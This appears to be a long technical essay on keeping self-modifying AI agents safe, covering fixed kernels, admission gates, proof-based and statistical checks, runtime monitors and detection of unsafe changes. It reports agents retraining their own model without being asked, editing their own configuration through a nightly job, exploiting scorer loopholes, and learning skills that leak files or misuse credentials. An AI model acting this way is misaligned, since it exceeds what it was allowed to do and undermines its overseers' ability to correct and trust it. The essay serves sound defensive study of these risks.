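Protecting an agent's code is not enough if the agent can change its behaviour by some other route. In September 2026 the AI lab Irregular tested a coding agent that maintained an application for translating ordinary language into an invented query language. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the testers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers, asked it to fix this, and gave it full command-line access. They did not ask it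 to train or replace a model. The agent trained a new version of the underlying model and put it into service, leaving the application's code unchanged. The agent itself ran on that model, so it had also replaced what determined its own behaviour.

A rule against the system editing its own code would not have stopped this change, which also had side effects. Irregular had planted six made-up values in the training data, including a fake access key, and the new model could reproduce three of them. Training can therefore carry a secret into the changeable part of the system, even if the original file is out of reach afterwards. In another test, the replacement model no longer refused something that the testers had trained the old model to refuse.

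An agent that can write directly to the model's weights can modify the model even when the training tools are switched off. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities gave a model its own weights and a Python workspace, with no training tools or internet access. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The researchers wanted the model to edit its weights, but an operator who wants to prevent such edits has to make the weights read-only or keep them on another machine.

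An agent can also modify itself through scheduled tasks. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that the agent OpenClaw set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. An operator who had forbidden the agent to edit that file during a conversation could still have missed the nightly job.

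A safeguard sometimes covers only one of two routes for unsafe changes. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a survey of threats, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined Hermes, an open-source agent that turns its experience into reusable skills, some of which contain executable code. Hermes has a security scanner for skills that come from outside, but by default it doesn't scan the skills the agent writes itself. Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks that hid harmful content in the material the agent learned from, and all 40 left something lasting behind through the unscanned route. Extending the scanner to that route would have helped little, because a scanner stops only what it detects. When they applied it to the 40 attacks, it blocked one.

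A designer can look for such gaps by checking who can write to each thing the agent's behaviour depends on: its model, weights, prompts, memory, tools, configuration and schedule. The Infinity Machine's kernel, for example, chooses which model runs, so an agent in a container cannot make the change that Irregular observed.

### When the guard is part of what evolves

The most serious objection to this whole approach comes from the same survey. Conventional security assumes a component that the attacker cannot modify, such as the part of an operating system that keeps one program out of another's memory. Lin and colleagues argue that self-evolving agents undermine this assumption. They write one step of evolution as

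$$W_{t+1}=\mathcal{A}_t(W_t,\phi_t,r_t)$$

where $W_t$ is the agent's current architecture, $\phi_t$ its score, $r_t$ the feedback from its environment, and $\mathcal{A}_t$ the procedure that produces the next version. The difficulty is that $\mathcal{A}_t$ is itself part of $W_t$. A permission check written into this architecture is therefore one more piece of code that the next step may rewrite.

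Selection can then favour rewrites that remove safeguards. Checking inputs, filtering outputs and keeping the means to undo an action all take time and sometimes block actions that would have earned points. Suppose a DGM agent solves 50% of its tasks with such a safeguard and 52% without it. If neither version has children yet, the DGM's formula for choosing parents gives them weights of 0.50 and 0.55, so the version without the safeguard is 10% more likely to be the next parent. Lin and colleagues add that small losses build up. If each generation complied with its safety rules 1% less than the one before, compliance would fall by about 40% after 50 generations, but the difference between any two neighbouring versions would be hard to notice.

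That figure illustrates the arithmetic and is not a measurement. To support the premise that safety reduces performance, the survey cites evidence that safety training makes a model worse at reasoning tasks. How fast selection would remove a particular check depends on how much the check hinders the agent, how often an edit happens to remove it, and whether it also helps with the tasks. A check that catches faulty code before the agent submits it would raise the score, so selection would tend to keep it. The objection is strongest for checks that protect someone other than the agent, such as the owner of the files.

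The natural reply is to keep the safeguard outside the part that evolves. Lin and colleagues recommend this themselves, comparing it to memory protection enforced by hardware. It works because selection acts on differences between versions, so if every version has to run in the same container and pass the same permission check, none can gain an advantage by leaving them out. The survey's claim that a self-evolving agent has no immutable component is true only of some designs. The DGM's archive and parent selection were fixed, as was the evaluator in Hyperagents. The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on safeguards inside the changeable part, but it doesn't show that prevention is impossible.

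### Who maintains the fixed part

The kernel is fixed only for the agent. Someone still has to write it and be able to correct its errors. In the Infinity Machine's search for undiscovered planets, Ganesan made four rewrites of the program that judged the agents' claims: two to close loopholes that agents had exploited, one after checking claims by hand, and one to fix a timing bug.

Agents can also supply material for the fixed part. In the autonomous mode, an agent writes the scoring program for its chosen problem. The kernel installs the program after running it on known cases and after a second agent has tried to fool it. In one run, the task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the best known solution needed 180. The agent entered the range of scores in reverse, so the known solution scored 0.455 and a record-breaking solution with 179 comparisons would have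 scored only 0.364. The system would have treated the better solution as worse and left it out of the final report.

The checks missed this because they tested whether the program accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, but not whether it ranked better solutions higher. No agent found a solution with 179, so the error did no damage. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on a chip-design task, but noticed it before any agent started work. A barrier that keeps agents from changing the fixed part also keeps them from correcting any wrong rule in it.

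Ganesan wrote the harness and the scoring programs for the operator-led tasks with Claude's help, and the agents inside the system are also Claude models. If Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of flaw, such a flaw could get into the kernel, and the agents that audit the scoring could then miss it.

Sheth and colleagues point out that constraints that suited a system early on may stop working as it acquires new skills. In the experiment with self-edited weights, for example, the largest model improved itself, while three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. An operator might leave the weights writable because the current model can do nothing useful with them, but switching to a stronger model would make that decision unsafe. The fixed part therefore needs a named person who may change it, a second person who reads the changes, and a new review whenever a stronger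 model replaces the current one.

### Harmful combinations of permitted tools

A fixed boundary may permit each of several tools for a good reason and still allow harm when an agent combines them. Lin and colleagues give the example of a tool that reads files and another that sends email, which together can send private files to a stranger. Evolution makes harmful combinations more likely, because a descendant can inherit its ancestors' tools and add more. The survey also cites tests of tool use in which even the safest agent had potentially severe failures 23.9% of the time.

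Checking every combination of tools soon becomes impractical. Twenty tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, not counting differences in the order in which the agent uses them or in what it passes from one to the next. Lin and colleagues conclude that a sandbox cannot stop permitted tools from forming a dangerous chain.

This is true of a sandbox that judges each tool separately, but a designer can also block a step that every harmful chain needs. Any chain that sends private files to a stranger must send data out, so turning off the network stops all such chains, including those nobody has thought of. The designer only has to name the harmful outcome and find a step it requires, without listing the combinations that could lead to it.

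Prevention stops working when the agent's job requires the step it would block. For example, an assistant that answers email has to read private messages and send new ones. The operator can limit it to approved recipients, which rules out leaks to everyone else, but the assistant may still send an approved recipient something meant for another person. The operator can't prevent this without stopping the assistant from doing its job, and so has to rely on detection.

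### What a narrow changeable part costs

The system cannot improve any component in the fixed part. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, describe this problem for open-ended search, which looks for a continuing stream of new things instead of the best answer to one question. They imagine two societies trying to develop a particular technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and restricts what they tell each other. The first society may publish the design of a weapon, and the second may never develop the technology. Ecoffet and colleagues do not claim to know the right balance, and they offer few firm recommendations.

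One proposed way to measure the difficulty of searching safely is to have a search find as many new behaviours for a robot as it can without ever trying one that drives the robot into a wall. This is hard because the usual way to learn that a behaviour causes a crash is to try it.

For software, isolation partly removes this conflict, because a bad version can fail inside a container without hurting anyone. The DGM's broken agents wasted only the resources used to make and test them. Strong isolation therefore allows a system more freedom to modify itself inside the container. The conflict returns when the finished agent has to work outside it, with real files and real people.

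Sheth and colleagues take the stricter view that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third. They support this with argument and examples, not measurements, and the container is at least a partial exception. Their practical proposals are more modest, and include keeping the search within a set distance of behaviours already known to be safe and limiting how much may change between versions, as the Infinity Machine's 12-file rule does. Both would exclude some good discoveries along with the bad ones. Sheth and colleagues accept looser limits for art and games, but want tighter ones where a failure could be severe or irreversible.

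The available results suggest that how much performance a system loses by having fixed components depends on which components are fixed. The DGM's procedure for proposing improvements was fixed and designed for coding. According to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*, the DGM scored close to zero on other kinds of task unless people adapted it by hand. Hyperagents, which can rewrite that procedure, improved their score from 0.060 to 0.372 at designing rewards for a simulated four-legged robot, but only matched the DGM on the coding benchmark Polyglot. So being able to rewrite the procedure helped where the fixed one had been a poor fit, and these gains did not require letting the system change its evaluator.

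The Infinity Machine has a similar case. Its kernel gives each agent a strategy from a fixed list, such as replacing the core algorithm or making one cautious improvement. The list was written for optimisation problems, and in the early runs only one strategy produced a gain. After a session on a quantum computing problem found nothing, Ganesan wrote a new list for mathematics by hand. In the next session, the system wrote a quantum state as a sum of ten simple terms, where the best known method needed twelve. This was a single comparison without a control, but it suggests that the fixed list was limiting the system. Editing the list would not have let an agent change its own grade, so by Ganesan's rule the list belonged in the genome. Ganesan now plans to let the meta agent propose new strategies, subject to the same gate as its other edits.

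## Checking each change before it is adopted

Fixed boundaries do not restrict edits to the parts of a system that are allowed to change, which is where self-modification is useful. An admission gate checks each of these proposed edits before it takes lasting effect. The gate is the hardest safeguard to classify because it both detects bad edits and prevents their adoption by rejecting them.

### When a gate counts as prevention

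A gate prevents unsafe changes from entering the lasting system if two conditions hold. First, the check must be sound, meaning that it never passes a change that is unsafe in the specified sense. Second, the system must have no other way to make a lasting change, such as writing to its files directly, retraining its model or editing the gate. If either condition fails, some sequence of permitted operations can still introduce an unsafe lasting change.

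A gate whose check sometimes errs is a detector that acts early. It has a hit rate $h$ and a false-alarm rate $f$ like any other detector, but its delay is zero generations, so a rejected change leaves no descendants to examine and nothing to roll back. If a fraction $p$ of proposals is unsafe, the unsafe share of the adopted changes is

$$\frac{(1-h)p}{(1-h)p+(1-f)(1-p)}$$

With the figures used earlier for a detector (1% of changes unsafe, 90% of those caught, 5% of harmless changes wrongly flagged), about one adopted change in 940 is unsafe, compared with one in 100 without the gate. This is a large improvement, but the gate still relies on detection, so any unsafe change it misses is adopted.

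The same gate can prevent one behaviour and detect another. For example, the Infinity Machine's gate prevents edits to the kernel, but its limits on test scores can catch only some of the harmful edits to the genome. Any gate that the system cannot bypass also prevents it from adopting a change that failed the check. How much this helps depends on the check, since a language model acting as reviewer may approve a harmful change because it raised the score.

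*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) calls the threat that an agent will bypass the gate the "guardian problem". It suggests keeping the gate out of the agent's reach and putting any change to the gate through the same test as every other change. The Gödel machine takes the second approach.

### Proof before every rewrite

The Gödel machine starts with two pieces of software, as Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes it. One is an ordinary problem solver that deals with the environment. The other is a proof searcher, which works from a set of axioms. These axioms describe how the hardware moves from one step to the next, what each operation costs, which inputs count as reward, what the designer knows about the environment, and the initial software itself. The machine tries to increase its utility, for example the expected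 sum of its rewards $r$ from the present time $t$ to the end of its life $T$:

$$u=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

The searcher runs small programs that build proofs line by line. A program can add an axiom or apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, but it has no instruction for inserting a line that doesn't follow. It can also write a candidate rewrite. The machine then checks whether the last line of the proof is a "target theorem", which states that making this rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the software as it is. If so, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

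In Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a rewrite must be better than keeping the current software, which would continue searching for better rewrites. Schmidhuber derives from this that each rewrite is globally optimal relative to the axioms and the initial search strategy. The Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmark does not compare adopting a change with waiting for a better one.

The machine cannot bypass the proof check, which is sound if the axioms are true. In that case, the check prevents rewrites that lower expected utility, but it can still allow unsafe ones. For example, if the axioms assign no penalty to deleting a user's files, the machine could prove that dropping a confirmation step saves time, and the check would allow the rewrite.

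Schmidhuber also notes that even a machine with unlimited computing power has to ignore some real improvements, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. A machine with limited time and memory has to ignore many more. These limits reduce its performance but do not weaken the guarantee, because the machine changes nothing without a proof.

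The practical obstacle is writing the axioms. To apply this gate to the DGM, someone would have to specify how Claude 3.5 Sonnet responds to any prompt a new harness might send it, and which programming problems it will meet. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, say the difficulty is obtaining such a model, and a proof based on it, for a complex learning system. The axioms can describe probabilities, so chance is not an obstacle in itself.

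### What a checker can decide in advance

Rice's theorem limits even a check for a single property of each new version, such as whether it will ever delete a file without asking. Henry Gordon Rice proved the theorem in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. It applies to semantic properties, which are properties of what a program does when it runs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

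The theorem does not apply to syntactic properties, which concern the program's text. A simple comparison can show whether the prompt file still contains the line about asking first, but not whether the agent will obey it.

The theorem rules out a checker that correctly classifies every program as safe or unsafe, but a checker can still be sound, meaning that it never approves an unsafe program. It can approve only the versions it can verify and reject the rest, including some that are harmless. The more good changes it rejects, the less useful it is, and a checker that rejects everything is sound but useless. A designer can reduce the number of good changes rejected by restricting the kinds of edits the agent can make. If the agent may only choose settings from a fixed list, for example, the checker has to handle far fewer programs than if the agent may write arbitrary code.

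Another approach is to watch each run of a version and halt it just before a violation, instead of predicting what the version will do. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) sets out which policies such a monitor can enforce. The monitor must be able to judge each run without comparing it to other possible runs. Every violation must also become apparent after a finite number of steps, as something bad that has already happened. Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, a technical term that is narrower than the everyday meaning of safety.

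One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and from then on halts the program if the program tries to send a message. The monitor doesn't need an analysis of the program's code, so it works equally well on a version that the agent has just written.

A monitor that watches a single run of a program can enforce restrictions on which operations the program may perform. It cannot enforce a general ban on leaking information, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. Similarly, it cannot enforce a requirement that a self-modifying agent behave the same in tests as in real use, because that requirement compares several runs. It also cannot enforce a promise that a user will eventually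 get access to a resource, because access may still come no matter how long the user has waited.

A stricter policy can replace one that a monitor can't enforce. A ban on all messages after any file read prevents leaks through those messages, but it also blocks harmless ones, and the strictest substitute permits no runs at all. Basin (2012) refined Schneider's setting to overcome several of its limitations, partly by separating the actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe. For example, a monitor can detect that a deadline has passed but can't prevent it from passing.

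For self-modification, a designer can therefore leave some checks out of the gate. If a monitor in the fixed part of the system blocks every deletion that lacks a recorded confirmation, the gate no longer has to predict whether a new version will ask for confirmation before deleting. The gate must still cover harm that no single step reveals, such as slightly worse advice from a new version.

### How errors add up over generations

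For such harm the gate has to rely on evidence that can mislead it, and its errors add up over a long run in the same way as breaches of an instruction. Suppose a run has 80 steps, like the DGM's main run, and at each step there is an independent 5% chance that the gate admits an unsafe change. The chance of at least one unsafe admission is

$$1-0.95^{80}\approx 0.98$$

By the fourteenth step, the system is more likely than not to have adopted an unsafe change. To keep the chance of this happening over the whole 80-step run to 5%, the chance $q$ at each step must satisfy $1-(1-q)^{80}=0.05$, which gives about 0.06%.

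If half of all proposed changes were unsafe, a gate with a 5% chance per step of admitting an unsafe change would catch 90% of the unsafe ones. To reduce that chance to 0.06%, it would have to catch about 99.9%. To be 95% confident that the rate is low enough, an operator would need about 4,700 independent trial steps in which the gate admitted no unsafe changes.

A real gate's errors are unlikely to be independent, because a gap in the tests that lets one kind of change through can let it through again. If errors tend to occur together, the chance of at least one is lower than 98%, but a run that has one will probably have several. An operator can avoid assuming independence by dividing the acceptable total chance of error by the number of steps. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so a 0.0625% chance of error at each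 of 80 steps keeps the total to at most 5%, however the errors are related.

This arithmetic is a problem for arguments that infer each version's safety from the safety of the one before. *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes "continual safety by induction": verify that a system is within a safety margin, make sure that each upgrade stays within it, and repeat. Mathematical induction works because every step is certain. If each step is only 95% certain, the probability that the argument holds through the eightieth version is less than 2%. The proposal also includes a mechanism that halts an unsafe system and returns it to a newly verified checkpoint, and it depends on that mechanism more than the word "induction" suggests.

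### An error budget for the whole run

Wu and colleagues build the whole-run limit into the gate. Their statistical Gödel machine replaces the proof with a test of whether the candidate scores better on average than the current version. A false adoption occurs when the gate adopts a candidate whose true average gain is zero or negative. The operator chooses a total risk $\delta$, say 5%, and the gate spends part of it on every test. One possible schedule for the $k$-th test is

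$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

This allots 2.5% to the first test, 0.83% to the second and 0.045% to the tenth. The shares never add up to more than $\delta$, however long the run lasts. If each test's chance of a false adoption stays within its share, the chance of any false adoption in the whole run is at most $\delta$, even if the errors aren't independent.

One version of the test works like a series of bets. Both versions attempt the same randomly chosen task, and $X_i$ is the candidate's score minus the current version's, a number between −1 and 1. A gambler starts with one unit of money and each time stakes a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of it on the candidate, which after $n$ tasks leaves

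$$E_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\lambda X_i)$$

If the candidate is no better than the current version, the chance that the money ever grows to $1/\alpha_k$ is at most $\alpha_k$. To be adopted, the first candidate therefore has to multiply the money by 40, and the tenth by 2,200. The gate can check the total after every task and stop as soon as the total reaches $1/\alpha_k$.

The guarantee also depends on procedure. The operator has to freeze the candidate, the current version and the scoring rule before looking at fresh data. The gate records each share as used before the test begins, and the share stays used even if the test fails or is interrupted. A restart must not reset the count. The scoring, the data and the record of used shares belong to the fixed part of the system, in a protected layer that no candidate can rewrite.

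Wu and colleagues tested the method on choosing how finely a program should divide up 36 functions to integrate them, a small problem whose answers they could calculate exactly. They ran 2,000 sequences of 40 rounds. At the looser of two accuracy requirements, a gate that relied on eight quick comparisons made at least one false adoption in 76.5% of the sequences, while the statistical Gödel machine made none. The machine's final success rate was also higher, at 77.7% against 75.8%, but it needed 8.9 times as many comparisons. At the stricter requirement, the extra comparisons brought no benefit, because the quick gate also made no false adoptions and did equally well.

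A second set of simulations compared the budget with an ordinary test that had a 5% error limit at every step. The ordinary test led to a false adoption in 3.35% to 3.95% of 40-round sequences, far below the maximum of 87% given by the previous section's arithmetic. The rate was lower because the 5% is a ceiling that applies only to candidates with no real gain, and clearly harmful ones almost never passed. The budget reduced the rate to between 0.15% and 0.20%, but nearly all the false adoptions it prevented were changes with no effect. It also rejected real improvements, so final performance was lower in all four settings. The 98% in the worked example is therefore a reason to worry about a gate that actually admits an unsafe change in 5% of steps, but a test with a nominal error limit of 5% may do much better.

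An error budget that shrinks with every test makes later improvements harder to adopt. In one calculation, a useful candidate had a 28.7% chance of passing at the 5% level but only a 4.6% chance at the stricter level used for the tenth test, with a maximum of 512 comparisons in both cases. Wu and colleagues prove that, with such a budget and a fixed limit on how strong the evidence from one test can be, the expected number of adoptions over an endless run is finite, so the system eventually stops changing.

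This gate counts as early detection under the definitions used here, because its chance of error is bounded but not zero. The bound also covers only the declared score, so a candidate that finishes more tasks because it drops the line about asking before deletions still validly earns its certificate. An operator could make safety the score, for instance by measuring the share of test cases in which the agent asks first. But once the agent asks every time, no candidate can improve that score, and the operator will want a rule that a change must not noticeably lower it.

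Such a rule can itself let errors accumulate. Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 study of updates to medical prediction software, in which Jean Feng and two co-authors examined "bio-creep", the gradual decline that occurs when each approved version may be slightly worse than the last. The Infinity Machine's gate lets an edit lose up to 0.03 relative to the current version, so ten edits could lose 0.30 in total. Comparing every candidate with one fixed reference version would prevent this.

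### Limiting how far an edit can go

A gate can also reject a change because of its size, regardless of its score. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives an example of why a designer might want this. An agent learns to sort points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. It switches to a polynomial one degree higher whenever that polynomial scores better on the available data.

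A polynomial of degree $d$ can reproduce any labelling of $d+1$ points. An agent with 20 training examples might keep raising the degree of its polynomial because each increase appears to be an improvement. At degree 19 it will score perfectly on those examples even if the labels are random, so its score can't be used to predict how it will do on new points.

The VC dimension, a standard measure of capacity, is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can fit under every possible labelling. Wang and colleagues prove that, when data come independently from one fixed but unknown source, an agent keeps a general guarantee of being able to learn if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of everything its modification policy can reach. Their "Two-Gate" rule therefore allows a change only if it lowers the error on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the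 capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of training data.

Of the two gates in the example, only the cap on degree is sound. A program can read the degree directly, so the cap prevents the agent from adopting a polynomial above the limit. The validation gate relies on a sample and can err. In other cases, a cap on each step may be too weak, because many small families can add up to a large one.

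It is far from clear what would correspond to the degree in a harness made of prompts, tools and stored memories. The theorem also covers only one kind of modification at a time, whereas a coding agent may make several kinds in one edit. It gives a good reason to distrust scores that rise while a system keeps growing, but it doesn't give the operator of a DGM a numerical limit to enforce.

In their 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues propose that the gate also test whether each candidate can still be corrected. Ordinary tests measure a version's current behaviour, but a version may behave well and still have become harder to correct. The gate would apply a standard set of corrections to each candidate, measure how much its behaviour improves on related cases, and reject it if the improvement is below a set minimum. This test is aimed at the fourth kind of unsafe change, the loss of the ability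 to be repaired.

The evidence comes from a small artificial task. A model that kept optimising past a set limit had almost the same accuracy as one that stopped there (0.915 against 0.917), but it gained 11.8% less from the same correction. The gains were tiny (0.0044 and 0.0050) and varied between runs by almost as much as their size, so the experiment only illustrates what such a test would measure.

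### Replaying old cases

Most working gates rely on tests that someone must choose. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, from September 2026, describes one such gate in detail. The agent makes lasting changes by writing rules for itself in plain language. When a monitor flags a failure, the agent studies the record and proposes a rule. The gate then replays up to three earlier sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two protected cases, which are recorded sessions that scored well on at least some measures.

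Let $\Delta_j(s_i)$ be the change in metric $j$ when the agent repeats session $s_i$ with the new rule, and let $\hat{\jmath}$ be the metric that the rule is meant to improve. The gate makes the rule permanent if

$$\exists i:\ \Delta_{\hat{\jmath}}(s_i)\ge 0.05 \quad\text{and}\quad \forall i,j:\ \Delta_j(s_i)>-0.05$$

The gate adopts a change only if it raises the target metric by at least 0.05 in at least one failed session and lowers no metric by 0.05 or more in any replayed session. Suppose an agent has been damaging the wrong files and proposes the rule "verify the target path before any destructive action". The gate adopts the rule if it raises the target metric by 0.30 and no other metric falls by 0.05 or more, but rejects it if another metric drops by 0.10, even if the rule fixes the original failure. The gate always compares new results with the score on record for the session, which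 avoids the gradual decline known as bio-creep in the cases it replays.

The experiment consisted of 16 paired runs, in which four models (two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic) each worked through four sets of tasks with and without the harness. The tasks involved everyday applications, a command line, and customer service for an airline and a shop. The agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate adopted 1,244. Of the rejected rules, 383 failed at replay, and 211 of these (55%) had fixed their target while damaging something else, so a gate that checked only the target would have adopted all 211.

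This is strong evidence that a local fix is a poor guide to a change's overall effect. It does not show what share of harmful changes the gate catches, since two protected cases, chosen without regard to what the rule was about, will miss a great deal of damage. Some of the 211 may also be false alarms, because agents vary from run to run and the gate replays each session only once. The gate checks four metrics on each of five sessions, for a total of 20 comparisons. If each comparison had an independent 5% chance of showing a drop of 0.05 through bad luck, 64% of harmless rules would fail. Nobody has measured the real chance, but repeating each replay a few times would be an easy way to estimate it.

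The average task score was higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. The experiment had no runs in which the agent's rules took effect without a prior check, so the improvement can't be credited to the gate. Runs with the harness cost 1.72 times as much overall and took between 1.7 and 7 times as long.

Where replay was impossible, the gate used a much weaker test with no protected cases. It checked the next three sessions and adopted the rule if the failure stopped or its rate fell by at least 0.05. If there was no earlier record, the gate set the earlier failure rate to 100%. A rule then passed unless the failure occurred in all three sessions, so a useless rule had an 87.5% chance of adoption if the failure occurred in half of all sessions. In the four command-line runs, which depended entirely on this test, the gate rejected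 nothing.

A rule has to be in force during its trial so that its effects can be measured. The gate can therefore prevent a rule from being kept, but not from affecting the system's behavior during the trial. A harmful rule could lead the system to delete a real file during the trial sessions, and rejecting the rule afterwards would not restore the file.

The design also assumes a non-adversarial agent. It offers no defence against an agent that manipulates the evaluator, stores a behaviour through some other channel, or writes a rule whose harm the metrics can't detect. An agent could write such a rule without bad intent. The metrics in the experiment measured task performance, so a rule to skip confirmations could easily pass. Operators can add their own outcome checks, and one for missing confirmations would let the gate catch this rule.

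Rules that pass separately can also do harm together. In the run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on everyday applications, the harness was ahead by 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks and behind by 0.016 in the last, as the average number of active rules rose from 13 to 70. Each rule had passed the gate, but the rules may have given conflicting guidance, or their number may have distracted the model. To catch such harm, the harness also replayed its stored cases under all the active rules together, but this second check looked for drops of 0.05 in individual cases, and the decline was smaller and spread over many tasks.

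### What a stricter gate turns away

To learn how many good changes a gate rejects, researchers have to find out how the rejected candidates would have performed, not just count them. Lin, Liu and colleagues did this in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (September 2026), using EvoPathBench, a benchmark in which agents trade in a simulated market. An agent goes through five learning episodes and may revise a written skill document after each one. The researchers save a copy of the document before the first episode and after every update, then test each copy on episodes that the agent never learns from.

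Researchers studied the gate that decides which changes are adopted by having a trading agent propose several candidate documents at each update. They tested every candidate on unseen episodes, whether or not the agent had adopted it, and compared open acceptance with a safeguarded version that required a candidate to improve the validation score and limited how much it could lose elsewhere. The safeguards cut harmful adoptions from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised missed improvements from 0% to 16.5%. "Harmful" here means worse trading results, so these figures show the trade-off between blocking harmful changes and missing useful ones, but don't measure how well a gate catches unsafe behaviour.

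The safeguards made the gate stricter but no more accurate. Validation results agreed with results on unseen episodes 56.9% of the time under open acceptance and 55.8% with the safeguards. The same weakness appeared when the gate had four candidates to choose from instead of one. The best candidate was better, but the version the agent kept fell further short of it.

Chance and unfamiliar conditions can both make a check misleading. Lin and colleagues ran one finished skill document 50 times on each of two episodes. On the episode that resembled the document's training, an agent with the document clearly outperformed one without it on average, but did worse in seven of the 50 runs. A check based on a single run would therefore have had a 14% chance of showing a loss. On the episode with changed conditions, the agent with the document did worse in 48 of the 50 runs. The document would probably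 have passed a check that used only familiar cases.

A gate can fail even when its measurements are accurate, as one update shows. The market had just changed, so a relation the agent had learned from no longer held. The validation set contained three tasks from before the change and one from after it, and the method accepted an update only if fewer than a quarter of these tasks got worse. The table gives each candidate's average change in score.

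| Candidate | Three earlier tasks | New task | All four | What would have adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.680 | +3.380 | +0.335 | None of the rules tried |
| B | −2.936 | +12.141 | +0.833 | Testing on the two most recent tasks only |
| C | +5.292 | −8.924 | +1.738 | Choosing the best average, with no limit on losses |

With four tasks, a single loss was enough to reject a candidate. A and B each did worse on one earlier task and C did worse on the new one, so the gate rejected all three and the agent learned nothing from the change. Removing the limit on losses would have been worse, because the gate would then have selected C, the candidate least suited to the new market.

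Protected cases preserve the system's old behavior, including behavior that should change. The scores do not show whether a loss on an old case is damage or a necessary revision. An operator can supply that information by marking the cases that must hold whatever the agent learns, such as asking before it deletes files. A candidate that fails a marked case should be rejected regardless of its score. If it fails only ordinary cases, a person can decide whether those cases are out of date.

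## Detection: finding an unsafe change that has been made

A gate that relies on tests will sometimes let an unsafe change through, and the version that carries it can then produce descendants. An operator can look for the change itself in the system's code, prompts or memory, or for its effects on the system's behaviour. The effects may appear long after the change is made. For example, a prompt line that tells the agent to skip confirmations has no effect until a task requires one.

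### A change can exist long before it does harm

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often unsafe changes later cause harm. It studied agents that save procedures from finished tasks as skills, written files that the agent can consult later. In the paper's example, a user asks for a script that sends a project's local settings file to a "team" address, and asks the agent to save this as the standard convention. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the project's standard scripts. The agent follows the saved skill and writes a script that posts the settings file to an outside server.

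The SkillMisevo-Bench benchmark consists of 25 sequences of 21 tasks each. Blocks of malicious and harmless tasks alternate, and each sequence ends with a new session of three harmless tasks. The test environment wipes everything except the agent's skills between tasks, so any lasting change in behaviour must come from them. Harm can carry over to the new session only if the agent wrote an unsafe skill earlier, then retrieved and followed it.

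Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for evolving skills. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved one in a new session, and 15 did harm in that session. In the other six, a monitor that checked only for harm in the new session would have missed the unsafe skills in the agent's library.

Timing also affects how much harm monitoring reveals. When the malicious tasks came early, the agents did harm in 40.7% of the harmless tasks they worked on while still learning, compared with 19.8% when the malicious tasks came late. Harm in the new session was about the same in both cases, which suggests that the skills learned late were no safer and that the agents simply had fewer tasks in which to use them before the new session began.

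Looking for unsafe changes can give an earlier warning than looking for the harm they cause, but it is difficult because someone has to recognise an unsafe change on sight.

### Comparing a version with its parent

A program can list every line that differs between a parent and its child. If the program runs in the fixed part of the system and compares stored copies, the agent can't hide an edit to the files being compared. The program will still miss changes made elsewhere, as when Irregular's agent retrained its model without changing the application's code.

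Most of the work is judging what the altered lines will do. The edit that removed the DGM's markers looked like tidying. Mao and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how legitimate the unsafe step in each unsafe skill would look to a reviewer. For AutoSkill, one of the methods they tested, the average was between 3.99 and 4.15 on all four agents. Zhang and colleagues say that repeated self-modification could make an agent's internal logic increasingly complex and hard to interpret, which would make later comparisons harder to read than early ones.

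Checking only that the safety instructions are still there can miss an unsafe change. Liu and Long (2026) report such a case in *Masked Erosion*. They ran GEPA, a widely available program that improves prompts by trial and selection, on an assistant whose notes held login details for several people. All three final versions kept the rules about credentials word for word. In two of them, however, GEPA had rewritten the template for the notes to include an instruction to log in with whatever credentials were stored there.

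The model that GEPA had worked with still obeyed the rules and did no harm. A weaker model, Qwen3-30B, used another person's credentials in 2 of 40 runs with one of these versions and in 5 of 40 with the other, but in none of 80 runs with the original. These numbers are small and come from three runs of the optimiser, but they show that a model's behaviour can get worse even when its rules are left intact.

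Text can also become unsafe without changing. Chen and colleagues point out that the same content may be harmless as background for one task, unsafe as a lasting memory and critical once it becomes a workflow rule. Comparing the wording would not reveal this, so the record has to include what each piece of text is allowed to influence.

### Following a change through the lineage

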